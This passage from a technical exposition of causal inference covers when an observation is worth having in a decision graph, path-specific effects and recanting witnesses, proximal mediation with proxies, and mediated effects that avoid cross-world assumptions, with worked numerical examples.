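where the decision-maker sees Z, W₁ and W₂. Let U₀, U₁ and U₂ be independent fair coins that come up 0 or 1, and let Z copy U₀. Each collider is the XOR of its two parents, written ⊕, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Y is 1 if X matches U₂. The decision-maker can now calculate

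Z ⊕ W₁ ⊕ W₂ = U₀ ⊕ (U₀ ⊕ U₁) ⊕ (U₁ ⊕ U₂) = U₂,

because each of the first two coins appears twice and cancels. If the coins come up 1, 0 and 1, for example, then Z, W₁ and W₂ are all 1, and 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1, which is the right answer.

Without Z, the decision-maker knows only which neighbouring coins agree. Turning over all three coins would leave W₁ and W₂ as they were but change U₂, so both values of U₂ are equally likely and the best expected outcome is again ½. The same pattern works for any number of colliders. (Everitt and colleagues use +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1 and multiply instead of taking the XOR, but the cancellation is the same.)

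If the decision-maker sees only a descendant of a collider, a chain of copies carries the collider's value to that descendant. If two such chains share a variable, the proof redirects the information path through that variable, which leaves fewer colliders, and repeats this until no chains meet. If the information path joins the control path before reaching Y, the comparison happens where they join, and the variables after that point pass the result on.

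Lee and Bareinboim state their theorem for a slightly different property, that the expected outcome changes when a policy loses an observation but otherwise behaves the same. Such a change doesn't by itself show that the best policy without the observation is worse than the best policy with it. For a single decision, the XOR model does show this, as Carey and colleagues explain in their review of the proof.

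### Where causal paths mislead

A simpler rule would be to ignore Z whenever every causal path from Z to Y goes through X, but this rule can fail. Once someone sets X, Z can no longer influence Y, yet observing Z may still help, just as the barometer reading is useful without influencing the weather. This can happen in two simple ways.

The first is a common cause. Let U be a fair coin that the decision-maker can't see. Z is a copy of U, and Y is 1 if X matches U and 0 otherwise. The only causal path from Z to Y is Z → X → Y, so under the simple rule Z could be ignored. But a decision-maker who sees Z can always match U, so Z is worth 0.5, as in the earlier coin game.

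The second is a collider. Let Z and U be independent fair coins, let W = Z ⊕ U, and let Y again be 1 if X matches U. The decision-maker sees Z and W but not U. Z affects W, but W affects Y only through the decision, so every causal path from Z to Y goes through X. Z also has no common cause with Y, and by itself it gives no information about U. But Z and W together determine U, since Z ⊕ W = U. W alone gives no information about U, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever U is. Without Z, then, the decision-maker can only guess, so Z is again worth 0.5.

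This is how a simple cipher works. U is the message, Z is a random key and W is the encrypted text. The key is unrelated to the message, but nobody can read the text without it. The type of laboratory test in Shachter's example is similar, because it helps the doctor interpret another observation.

The simple rule can also fail in the other direction, by keeping observations that the decision-maker could drop. In the university example, the rule would keep race, because race has a causal path to grades that doesn't go through the prediction. But that path runs through the high school, which the predictor already observes.

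### When causal paths are enough

The simple rule is safe if the decision-maker sees every variable earlier than X and there are no hidden common causes. Following an open path from Z towards Y shows why.

The path can't begin with an arrow into Z. The variable at the other end would be a cause of Z and therefore earlier than X, so the decision-maker would see it and it would block the path. The first arrow must therefore point away from Z. If it leads to X or to another observation, that variable blocks the path unless it is a collider. If it is a collider, the next variable on the path is one of its causes, which the decision-maker also sees, so that cause blocks the path instead.

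The arrow must therefore lead to some variable later than X. The decision-maker hasn't seen this variable or any of its effects, so it can't be an open collider, and the next arrow must also point onward. This repeats at every step until the path reaches Y. So the only open paths are causal paths from Z to Y that avoid both X and the other observations. If there are none, the decision-maker can ignore Z.

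Backgammon comes close to meeting these assumptions, since both players can see the whole board. Earlier moves affect the result only through the current position, so a player whose opponent follows a known strategy can ignore them. Earlier moves are worth remembering against an opponent whose strategy is unknown, because they show how that opponent tends to play. Those habits are a hidden common cause of the opponent's past and future moves.

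A hidden common cause does not invalidate the test if it affects only variables later than X, because those variables are unknown when the decision-maker acts, and an unknown collider blocks the path. A hidden common cause of X and Y, such as motivation in the homework example, does not invalidate the test either, because the new rule removes the arrow into X.

### From possible value to actual value

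An observation can pass the test and still be worthless, as the patient's age was in the clinic. To see what makes the difference, let Z be a fair coin that the decision-maker can see, with an arrow to Y, and let the average of Y be:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| z = 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Z affects Y, since z = 1 adds 0.2 whichever action the decision-maker takes. But x = 1 is the better action in both rows. Choosing it every time gives an average of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6, and seeing Z can't improve on that.

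Swapping the two numbers in the bottom row makes x = 0 give 0.7 and x = 1 give 0.4. A decision-maker who sees Z then chooses x = 1 when z = 0 and x = 0 when z = 1, which still gives 0.6 on average. Without Z, either action gives 0.45 on average, so Z is now worth 0.15.

Observing Z helps only if it can change which action is best. Z is worthless exactly when, for each combination of the other observations' values, a single action is best (or tied for best) whatever Z turns out to be.

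This makes worthless observations with open paths common. Two variables with an open path between them are independent only by coincidence, and a slight change to the numbers would usually make them dependent. But a worthless observation can easily stay worthless after such a change. In the table above, any of the four numbers could change by 0.1 and x = 1 would still be the better action in both rows. If the four numbers were independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, the same action would be best in both rows half the time.

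In an exercise in Mahajan's notes, the decision can ignore an observation in one case but not in the other. There are three actions, each with a cost, and two observations, C and Z, each with two possible values. Z gives information about the unseen variable W whatever the value of C. When C = 1, the same action has the lowest expected cost for both values of Z, but when C = 2, the best action depends on Z. Using Z lowers the overall expected cost from 1.75 to 1.70, and all of the reduction comes from the case where C = 2.

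In linear models like Wright's, no observation of this kind is material, however many open paths the graph has, because each unit of X adds the same amount to Y regardless of everything else. The best choice of X is therefore always the same. If an hour of homework raises every student's expected score equally, a teacher who cares only about scores should set everyone the maximum, whether or not they are in the programme and however motivated they are.

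Z can be material only if the effect of X varies with Z, and even that may not be enough. In the earlier worked example, extra homework raised the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.3 outside the programme and from 0.2 to 0.8 inside it. The effect was three times as large inside the programme, but both groups gained, so the teacher could still give the extra homework to all students.

But suppose that supervising a student's extra homework costs the school the equivalent of 0.4 of a pass. The homework is now worthwhile inside the programme, where it adds 0.6, but not outside it, where it adds 0.2. If half the students are in the programme, the school averages 0.15 per student, net of costs, whether it gives the extra homework to everyone or to no one. Giving it only to students in the programme raises the average to 0.25, so knowing who is in the programme is worth 0.10 per student.

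## Effects along chosen paths, 2005–2026

Natural direct and indirect effects divide an effect into two parts, one that passes through a mediator and one that doesn't. With two mediators there are more paths, and someone may want to know how much of the effect passes along just one. Pearl's 2001 paper also defined these path-specific effects, and researchers have since worked out which of them can be calculated from experiments or records.

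### One value for each arrow

In a trial described by Steen and Vansteelandt, 1,249 unemployed people, chosen at random, got an invitation to workshops on finding a job, and another 552 got a booklet of tips. Let A be 1 for the workshops and 0 for the booklet, Z a person's confidence, M whether they find work, and Y their mental health afterwards. The workshops might affect mental health along four causal paths:

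- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → Z → Y
- A → Z → M → Y

One can isolate some of these paths by giving each arrow out of A its own value, active (1) or baseline (0), and passing the results down the graph. Suppose the arrow A → M carries 1 and the other two carry 0. A person's confidence is then Z(0), the level they would have with only the booklet. Their employment is M(1, Z(0)), because it responds to the workshops and to that level of confidence. Their mental health is Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0))). The effect along A → M → Y is the average of this quantity minus the average of Y under A = 0. It is the benefit the workshops would have if all they did was help people find work by means other than confidence, such as better applications.

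Three arrows leave A, so there are eight ways to assign the values. None of them separates A → Z → Y from A → Z → M → Y, since both paths begin with the same arrow. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, gives a rule that covers every choice of paths. It starts at Y and looks at each arrow into it:

- If the arrow comes from A, it carries 1 if it is on a chosen path and 0 if not.
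- If it comes from another variable and is not on a chosen path, it carries the value that variable would have under A = 0.
- If it comes from another variable and is on a chosen path, one applies the same rule to that variable to find its value.

For the path A → Z → M → Y alone, the rule gives Y(0, Z(0), M(0, Z(1))). The general form is Y(a₁, Z(a₂), M(a₃, Z(a₄))), where a₁ is the value of A used along A → Y, a₂ along A → Z → Y, a₃ along A → M → Y and a₄ along A → Z → M → Y.

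Switching the four values from 1 to 0 one at a time splits the total effect into four parts that always add up. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, use this sequence:

1. Y(1, Z(1), M(1, Z(1)))
2. Y(0, Z(1), M(1, Z(1)))
3. Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(1)))
4. Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0)))
5. Y(0, Z(0), M(0, Z(0)))

The average drop from each line to the next is the effect along one path. As with natural effects, the size of each path's effect can depend on the order in which the paths are switched, and four paths have 24 possible orders.

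### The recanting witness

Suppose that the noise terms are independent and that A, Z, M and Y are all on record. The average of the fourth line is then

E[Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0)))] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, z, m] P(m | A = 1, z) P(z | A = 0),

where the sum runs over all values of z and m. This is the usual formula for the average outcome under A = 0, except that the factor for M has A = 1. Each factor uses the value on the arrow from A into that factor's variable. The mediation formula is the special case without Z.

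In an invented example, 40% of people are confident without the workshops. With confidence held fixed, the workshops raise the share who find work from 50% to 80% among the confident and from 20% to 30% among the rest. A job raises the chance of good mental health by 0.4 for confident people and by 0.1 for the others. The effect along A → M → Y is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.054.

The same steps fail for A → Z → M → Y. They lead to

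E[Y(0, Z(0), M(0, Z(1)))] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, z, m] P(m | A = 0, z′) P(Z(0) = z, Z(1) = z′),

and the last factor is a problem. It is the share of people who would have confidence z without the workshops and z′ with them, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Assuming independent noise doesn't help, because Z(0) and Z(1) depend on the same noise term, the one in Z's own equation.

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call Z in this example a recanting witness, after a witness who takes back their testimony. In general, a variable R is a recanting witness if a chosen path runs from A through R to Y and another route from R to Y is on no chosen path. R must then take its active value for one route and its baseline value for the other. They proved that, with independent noise, experiments identify a path-specific effect if and only if it has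 no recanting witness.

This rules out the question that the job-search researchers wanted to answer, which was how much of the benefit came from finding work. That effect includes A → M → Y and A → Z → M → Y but leaves out A → Z → Y, so confidence is a recanting witness, and measuring it doesn't solve the problem. It is also the reason why the mediation formula can't adjust for a common cause of mediator and outcome if that common cause is itself an effect of A. The researchers could still estimate the effect along A → M → Y alone. They could also estimate the combined effect of the two paths through confidence, the drop from the second line of the sequence to the fourth, because only the line in between requires two values of Z. (Le and colleagues study substitutes for the two separate effects, called recanting twins.)

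Stronger assumptions about the equations can avoid the problem. Le and colleagues show that if the outcome is linear in Z and M, with no interaction between them, the two effects depend only on averages available from the data. It would also be enough for the workshops to raise everyone's confidence by the same amount, since Z(0) would then determine Z(1).

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

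To prove that a recanting witness makes an effect unidentified, Avin and colleagues built two models that agree on every experiment but disagree on the effect. In terms of the workshops (and with the two values of A swapped), their example goes as follows. People find work exactly if they are confident. Their mental health is good, Y = 1, if they are confident, have a job or win a fair coin toss. The workshops affect nothing but confidence, and there are three equally common types of people, who are confident under these conditions:

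| Type | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only without the workshops | With or without them |
| 2 | Only with the workshops | Only with the workshops |
| 3 | Only with the workshops | Never |

In both models, a third of people are confident without the workshops and two thirds with them. A trial can measure these two proportions but can't show which people would be confident with or without the workshops. Everything after confidence works the same way in both models, so experiments that also set Z or M give identical results.

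The effect along A → Z → M → Y combines a person's confidence without the workshops with the job they would have after attending them. In the first model, everyone is confident in one situation or the other, so Y = 1 for everybody. In the second, Y depends on the coin toss for people of the third type, so its average is 5/6. The average of Y under A = 0 is 2/3 in both models, so the effect along this path is 1/3 in the first and 1/6 in the second. The total effect is 1/6 in both.

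With these equations for M and Y, the two models are the extreme cases, and the trial's results imply an effect between 1/6 and 1/3. If workshops never destroy a person's confidence, the effect is 1/6, but the trial can't confirm that assumption.

### An identified and an unidentified effect in one graph

Avin and colleagues' main example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may get antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

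One might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. Headaches have no other route to survival, so holding painkillers at baseline has the same result as holding the arrow from AZT to headaches at baseline. There is no recanting witness. The chance of survival under this arrangement is

Σ P(survival | do(AZT = 1, headaches = h)) P(headaches = h | do(AZT = 0)),

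summed over h, and experiments can supply both factors.

The same question about antibiotics has no such answer because pneumonia is a recanting witness. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The direct effect must be calculated using whether a patient would have pneumonia on AZT, while the effect through antibiotics must be calculated using whether the same patient would have it without AZT.

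The two questions have similar wording and similar defining formulas, but they differ in whether one can move every baseline value up the graph to an arrow that leaves the cause. Avin and colleagues showed that this is possible for every identified effect. In the job-search graph, the identified averages are therefore exactly the eight that come from assigning values to the three arrows out of A.

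### Hidden common causes

When a graph has a hidden common cause, an effect can be unidentified even without a recanting witness. For instance, the natural direct effect is unidentified in the homework example, where motivation is unmeasured.

Shpitser extended the criterion to such cases. After removing A from the graph, one sorts Y and its remaining causes into groups called districts. Two variables share a district if a double-headed arrow, or a chain of them, connects them. A district is recanting if one arrow from A into it starts a chosen path to Y and an arrow from A into it, possibly the same one, starts a path that isn't chosen. Experiments identify the effect if and only if no district is recanting. If none is, ordinary records identify the effect exactly when they identify the total effect of A on Y.

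Homework (M) and the exam score (Y) form one district because motivation affects both. The natural direct effect assigns the value 1 to the arrow into the score and 0 to the arrow into homework, so the district is recanting.

Some hidden common causes leave the effect along A → M → Y identified. Suppose that an unmeasured trait, such as temperament, affects both confidence and mental health in the job-search graph. The districts are then {Z, Y} and {M}. For this effect, the arrow from A into M carries 1 and both arrows from A into {Z, Y} carry 0, so the same formula as before identifies it. However, the hidden trait prevents identification of the effect along A → Y alone, because that effect requires 1 on the arrow from A into Y and 0 on the arrow from A into Z, which is in the same district as Y.

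Shpitser's example is HIV treatment. Antiretroviral drugs can have side effects that lead patients to skip doses. If a drug does little for survival overall, it may be weak, or it may be a good drug that people don't take. Shpitser's graph covers two months of treatment. Unmeasured general health affects both the drug's toxicity and survival. The aim is to find the effect that runs from treatment through adherence (whether patients take the drug as prescribed) to survival. Toxicity in both months shares a district with survival, while adherence in each month has its own district, so the effect is identified.

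Small changes to this graph can make the path-specific effect unidentifiable. If second-month toxicity and second-month adherence share a hidden cause, their districts merge, and the merged district is recanting. If first-month adherence affects second-month toxicity, first-month adherence becomes a recanting witness. An effect of adherence on later toxicity seems realistic, since patients who skip doses take in less of the drug.

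Even a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome can be harmless. Steen and Vansteelandt consider a graph where another variable, L, carries the whole effect of A on M and influences Y only through M. The districts are {L} and {M, Y}, and only one arrow from A enters each, so neither can be recanting for the natural effects. If A is randomised, the average needed for the natural direct effect is

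E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, L = l] P(L = l | A = 0),

with the sum over l. M has dropped out of the formula because L can stand in for it.

In the homework example, L might be the hours of supervised study the school gives each student, with L = 0.5A + ε₁ and M = L + U, where U is motivation. As before, Y = 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.6U + ε. Substituting for M gives Y = 0.3A + 0.4L + U + ε. Motivation is unrelated to A and L, so a regression of the score on the programme and supervised study gives the correct coefficients, 0.3 and 0.4. The direct effect is 0.3 and the mediated effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the regression used homework instead of supervised study, motivation would bias both coefficients.

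### Effects within a subgroup

A researcher may want a path-specific effect for one group, such as women or students with low marks. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) shows that this effect can be unidentified even when the effect for the whole population is identified.

Suppose a school enrols students in a programme based partly on last year's exam mark. A quiet home raised that mark and also helps students do homework this year. Talent raised the mark too, and also helps in this year's exam. The school knows the mark but not how talented students are or how quiet their homes are. If talent and quiet at home are unrelated, homework and this year's exam score have no hidden common cause. In that case, adjusting for the mark when estimating the programme's effects identifies the natural direct and indirect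 effects for the school as a whole.

Among students with the same mark, though, those from noisy homes tend to be more talented, since they did as well under worse conditions. The mark is a collider, and restricting to one value of it opens a path between homework and this year's score. An effect for students with a given mark therefore includes the mark in the calculation, and the mark joins homework and score in a single recanting district.

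Malinsky and colleagues give an algorithm for such effects. It first gives each arrow out of A a separate copy of A, which turns a path-specific effect into an ordinary intervention that sets the copies to different values. (Whether anyone could set them separately in reality is a further question, which Robins and colleagues take up.) The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Find the variables defining the subgroup for which observing a value is equivalent to setting it, and treat them as set.
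2. Identify the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining variables, using the results on districts.
3. Divide by the distribution of those remaining variables.

Malinsky and colleagues proved that the algorithm is complete, so if it finds no formula for an effect, the effect is not identified.

### When nobody has measured the witness

The district criterion assumes that researchers can observe any variable drawn in the graph if they need to, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) notes. The formula for the effect along A → M → Y uses Z, but if Z is a trait like confidence or self-discipline, it may not be in the data. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows that two proxies, observed variables that reflect Z, can take its place. Wu and colleagues call Z a recanting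 witness because it would be one for the natural indirect effect through M, although the effect along A → M → Y has none in the strict sense.

Call the proxies V and W. Leaving out background variables such as age, the method works as follows:

1. Among people with A = 0, find a function h₀(W, M) whose average equals the average of Y for every combination of V and M.
2. Among people with A = 1, find a function h₁(W) whose average equals the average of h₀(W, M) for every value of V.
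3. Average h₁(W) over the people with A = 0.

The result equals E[Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0)))]. The three steps replace the earlier formula's factors for Y under A = 0, M under A = 1 and Z under A = 0.

A linear example shows why a noisy proxy is good enough. Let W = Z + noise, M = A + Z + noise and Y = 2M + 3Z + noise. Then h₀ = 2M + 3W, because the noise in W averages out. Under A = 1, M is on average 1 + Z, so h₁ = 2(1 + W) + 3W = 2 + 5W. Among people with A = 0, the average of h₁ is 2 + 5E[Z(0)] and the average outcome is 5E[Z(0)]. The effect is therefore 2, which is the product of the coefficients along A → M → Y. Finding h₀ requires the second proxy, because W measures Z imperfectly and a plain regression of Y on M and W would give W a coefficient below 3.

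The method requires several assumptions about the proxies:

- Given Z and A, V is independent of M and Y. The cause A may affect V.
- Given Z, W is independent of A, V and M. W may affect Y.
- V varies enough with Z that two functions of Z with the same average at every value of V must be the same function. If the variables are discrete, each proxy generally needs at least as many values as Z.
- The functions h₀ and h₁ exist.

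Cross-world independence must also hold, as must the usual assumptions about measured common causes, although Z and Y may have a hidden one.

Wu and colleagues also derive two formulas that use weights based on V, and combine all three into one estimator. It converges to the true value if at least one of four sets of component models is correct. They tested it on simulated data in two set-ups, each with 300 runs. With 1,000 people per run, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time in one set-up and 91.7% in the other. When one or both proxies were treated as the witness itself, the intervals contained the true value only 20.7% to 33.7% of the time. The simulated relationships were nearly all linear and the proxies met the assumptions by design, so the test shows how much the method helps when it applies, but not how well it works with imperfect proxies.

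Wu and colleagues also applied the method to an American survey that followed young people from high school to 2013. A is a college-preparatory track rather than a general one, M is a score on tests of academic ability, Y is the hourly wage, and Z is unmeasured traits such as self-discipline. V covers lateness, absences and time spent on homework, and W covers suspensions, fights and arrests. The effect through test scores was a gain of $3.18 an hour (95% interval 1.17 to 5.20) when the other paths were held at the college-preparatory track, and a loss of $3.47 (0.46 to 6.47) when they were held at the general track.

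They suggest that academic ability pays only in combination with traits like self-discipline, and that able people without these traits get into more conflicts at work and change jobs more often. The proxies make this hard to accept at face value. The method requires homework and absences to be unrelated to test scores, given a student's self-discipline and track, but homework presumably improves test scores. It also requires suspensions to be unrelated to absences, given self-discipline, but a suspension itself keeps a student out of school. The standard estimates of the natural indirect effect, which assume no recanting witness, show much the same pattern, with a gain of $4.18 and a loss of $4.00, though the interval for the loss includes a gain of $3.01.

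## Mediated effects without cross-world assumptions, 2010–2026

The formulas for natural and path-specific effects assume cross-world independence, for example that a person's outcome under one treatment, Y(1, m), is independent of the same person's mediator under the other, M(0). No experiment on A and M can test this assumption unless researchers can rerun the system exactly, as they can with a computer program. New work still relies on it; *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026), for example, adopts it while noting that it isn't testable. Since 2010, other researchers have developed kinds of mediated effect that don't require it.

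### A common cause that no experiment on A and M can detect

Robins and colleagues show how cross-world independence can fail without anyone noticing. Their example is a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in an area where shops already sell it. The drug kills larvae in the eye, but the immune reaction to the dead larvae damages some patients' sight. Only people in the trial have access to a clinic that treats such reactions. A is whether someone is in the trial, M is whether they take the drug, and Y is whether they keep good sight. Researchers randomly assign the drug within the trial, while people outside it choose whether to take it.

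To put invented numbers on this, suppose that half the population accepts medical care and half avoids it. Outside the trial, those who accept care buy the drug and the others don't. Inside it, half of each group gets the drug. The chances of keeping good sight are:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No clinic | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Clinic, person accepts care | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Clinic, person avoids care | 0.4 | 0.5 |

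The natural direct effect is the benefit of the clinic if people took the drug as they do outside the trial. Everyone on the drug would be willing to use the clinic, so with the clinic the share with good sight would be ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.65. Without the clinic it is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.45, so the effect is 0.20. The mediation formula gives only 0.10, because it uses the average outcome of everyone on the drug in the trial, including people unwilling to use the clinic. That average is 0.7, so the formula puts the share with good sight with the clinic at ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55.

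A person's attitude to care affects whether they take the drug only when they are outside the trial, and how well the drug works only when they are inside it. M and Y have no hidden common cause within either setting, but attitude to care is a hidden common cause of M(0) and Y(1, 1). An experiment that randomised both A and M would not reveal this, because the average outcome for each combination of A and M would match the existing data.

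### Two meanings of one graph

Whether the mediation formula applies depends on which causal model the graph represents. Pearl's model (the NPSEM-IE) has independent noise terms, which makes all of a person's possible mediators independent of all their possible outcomes. Robins's 1986 model (the FFRCISTG) makes M(a) independent of Y(a, m) for each treatment a, but allows M(0) and Y(1, m) to be related. It assumes less than Pearl's, so every system that fits Pearl's model also fits Robins's, but not the other way round.

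In the river-blindness example, the graph with arrows A → M, A → Y and M → Y is correct under Robins's model but needs a double-headed arrow between M and Y to be correct under Pearl's. Robins and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "this is the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until one specifies the model.

Robins's model still limits what the natural direct effect can be. If M and Y are yes-or-no variables, E[Y(1, M(0))] is at least

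Σₘ max{0, P(M = m | A = 0) + P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) − 1}

and at most

Σₘ min{P(M = m | A = 0), P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m)}.

The two probabilities in each term are the share of people with M(0) = m and the share with Y(1, m) = 1. The bounds come from the smallest and largest possible overlap between two groups of these sizes. In the example, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.9. Subtracting 0.45 puts the natural direct effect between −0.25 and 0.45, so the data don't show whether the clinic helps.

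### Splitting the treatment

Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed a way around the problem in 2010. They noticed that Pearl's arguments for the importance of natural direct effects often described changing the treatment without intervening on the mediator. Nicotine-free cigarettes are an example. Let A be smoking, M high blood pressure and Y a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has the blood pressure of a non-smoker but otherwise the risks of a smoker, which is what Y(1, M(0)) describes.

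Let N be exposure to nicotine and O exposure to everything else in cigarettes. Y₀₁ and M₀₁ are the outcome and blood pressure a person would have with N = 0 and O = 1, and the other subscripts are read the same way. The separable direct effect is E[Y₀₁ − Y₀₀], and the separable indirect effect is E[Y₁₁ − Y₀₁].

In a trial of quitting, smokers get both components and quitters get neither, so nobody has N = 0 and O = 1. The trial can still identify the average of Y₀₁:

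1. E[Y₀₁] = Σₘ E[Y₀₁ | M₀₁ = m] P(M₀₁ = m)
2. = Σₘ E[Y₁₁ | M₁₁ = m] P(M₀₀ = m)
3. = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0)

Line 1 groups people by blood pressure. Line 2 makes two substitutions. Replacing M₀₁ with M₀₀ requires that, without nicotine, the other substances do not change the distribution of blood pressure. Replacing the average of Y₀₁ with that of Y₁₁ requires that people exposed to the other substances who have the same blood pressure have the same risk with and without nicotine. Line 3 holds because A was randomised and sets both components.

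The derivation gives the mediation formula, but no line of it combines two treatments of the same person. A trial with four groups, one for each combination of N and O, could check both conditions in line 2, but the original trial of quitting can't. If the rate of heart attacks among people given nicotine-free cigarettes in the four-group trial differed from the formula's prediction, at least one of the assumptions would be false. Nobody has to set blood pressure directly, which is an advantage when it is unclear what setting the mediator would mean.

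The method needs three assumptions about the components:

- **They exist.** Anyone can invent two copies of A and call them N and O, but no trial could set the copies to different values. Finding one real component is enough, since A can take the place of the other. For example, nobody can assign a job applicant's race, but researchers can change the name on an application. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, describes several such experiments, known as audit studies.
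- **Each acts by its own route.** Nicotine must not cause heart attacks except through blood pressure, and the other substances must not affect blood pressure.
- **M and Y have no hidden common cause in a trial of the components.** In the river-blindness example, the clinic is a component of being in the trial. If a clinic opened outside the trial after people had chosen whether to take the drug, 90% of those on the drug would keep good sight, compared with 70% in the trial. An experiment on the component would therefore reveal the problem that experiments on A and M miss.

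How believable these assumptions are depends on the treatment. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes them as reasonable for some vaccine trials, where immunity and side effects may come from different ingredients, but more contentious elsewhere.

### When a component affects a third variable

Suppose that smoking also reduces physical fitness, L, which affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. If only one component affects fitness, the average of Y₀₁ is

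Σ E[Y | A = 1, l, m] P(m | A = 0, l) P(l | A = a),

summed over l and m, with a = 0 if that component is nicotine and a = 1 if it is the other substances. If both components affect fitness, the last factor would have to describe people with N = 0 and O = 1. The trial has no such people, so it doesn't identify the effect.

In general, the trial identifies such effects if and only if no variable is directly affected by both components. This condition corresponds to the rule about recanting witnesses, but it concerns physical substances, so a four-group trial can help determine whether it holds. Path-specific effects with more paths work the same way if the treatment has a separate component for each arrow out of A. Tar, nicotine and the rest of the cigarette might be three such components.

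### Drawing the mediator at random

Another approach leaves the treatment whole and gives each person a mediator value by lottery. Let G(0) be a random draw from the distribution that M has under A = 0, usually among people with the same background characteristics. The randomised interventional effects are:

- direct: E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))]
- indirect: E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]

The draw is unrelated to anything else about the person, so E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] P(M(0) = m) by construction. The derivation of the mediation formula needed cross-world independence for the same step. In the river-blindness example, the formula's 0.55 correctly answers a different question: what share of people would keep good sight if they all had a clinic and a lottery gave half of them the drug?

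Interventional effects are also identified when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as in the job-search example, where workshops affect confidence, Z. If the noise terms are independent,

E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, z, m] P(z | A = 1) P(m | A = 0),

where the sum runs over z and m. This has made them popular in applied work. One disadvantage is that the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the ordinary total effect, because people may fare differently with a random mediator value than with their own.

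### An indirect effect with nobody affected

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposed that any measure of mediation should, at minimum, be zero when the treatment affects no individual's outcome through the mediator. The natural indirect effect always meets this sharp null criterion, but the interventional indirect effect may not.

Miles's counterexample can be illustrated with the educational programme from earlier. Half the students do extra homework with or without the programme, and they pass only if they do it. The other half do extra homework only in the programme, but they pass in the programme and fail outside it whether or not they do extra homework. The programme therefore changes nobody's result by changing their homework, because it changes homework only for the second half, whose results don't depend on it.

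Now suppose everyone is in the programme and their homework is drawn at random. Under G(1), all students do the homework and all pass. Under G(0), half do it. All the students who don't need it pass, and so do half of those who need it, so the pass rate is ¾. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 1 − ¾ = ¼.

If the school knew the two groups in advance, it could hold a separate lottery in each, and the effect would be zero. In Miles's version, one can tell the groups apart only by how they respond to the treatment, since it raises a measured variable in one and lowers it in the other. This is enough to identify the interventional effect but not to correct it. (The full example also makes homework slightly random to ensure overlap, so the effect can come as close to ¼ as one likes without reaching it.)

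Miles quotes a reply that Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had given in 2017. They thought such cases would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. But some overlap isn't enough to make the measure reliable, as Miles also proved, because it can still have the wrong sign. Suppose that:

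- 40% of students never do the homework and would pass only if they did
- 50% do it only outside the programme, and pass in the programme regardless
- 10% do it only in the programme, and pass only if they do it

The mediated effect is positive for the last group and zero for everyone else, so the natural indirect effect is 0.10. But the programme lowers the share who do the homework from 50% to 10%, and homework affects the outcome for half the students in the programme, so the interventional indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20.

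A better defence of interventional effects is that they are relevant to policy questions. Miles accepts this, particularly for research on disparities, where researchers often want to know what would happen to a disadvantaged group if its mediator had the same distribution as an advantaged group's. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) takes this view in a study of the gender pay gap in western Germany. Nabi and Benkeser are less convinced, because doctors, for example, rarely assign anything by a random draw from such a distribution.

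One number can therefore support different claims. Miles discusses an estimate from Nigeria of whether adherence explains why one combination of HIV drugs fails more often than another. The mediation formula gives 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. If this estimate were exactly right, it would mean that if everyone were on the first combination, failures would be 0.14 percentage points more common with that combination's adherence pattern than with the other's. Without further assumptions, it would not be evidence that adherence mediates the effect for even one patient.

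### Recanting twins

Díaz found a way of using random draws that meets a version of the sharp null criterion for each path. In the job-search example, confidence (Z) is a recanting witness for the two paths that lead through it to mental health (Y), one of them by way of employment (M). Where a natural effect would need both Z(0) and Z(1), Díaz's method replaces one of them with a recanting twin, T(0) or T(1), which is a random draw from its distribution:

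- A → Z → Y: E[Y(0, Z(1), M(1, T(1))) − Y(0, Z(0), M(1, T(1)))]
- A → Z → M → Y: E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, Z(1))) − Y(0, T(0), M(1, Z(0)))]

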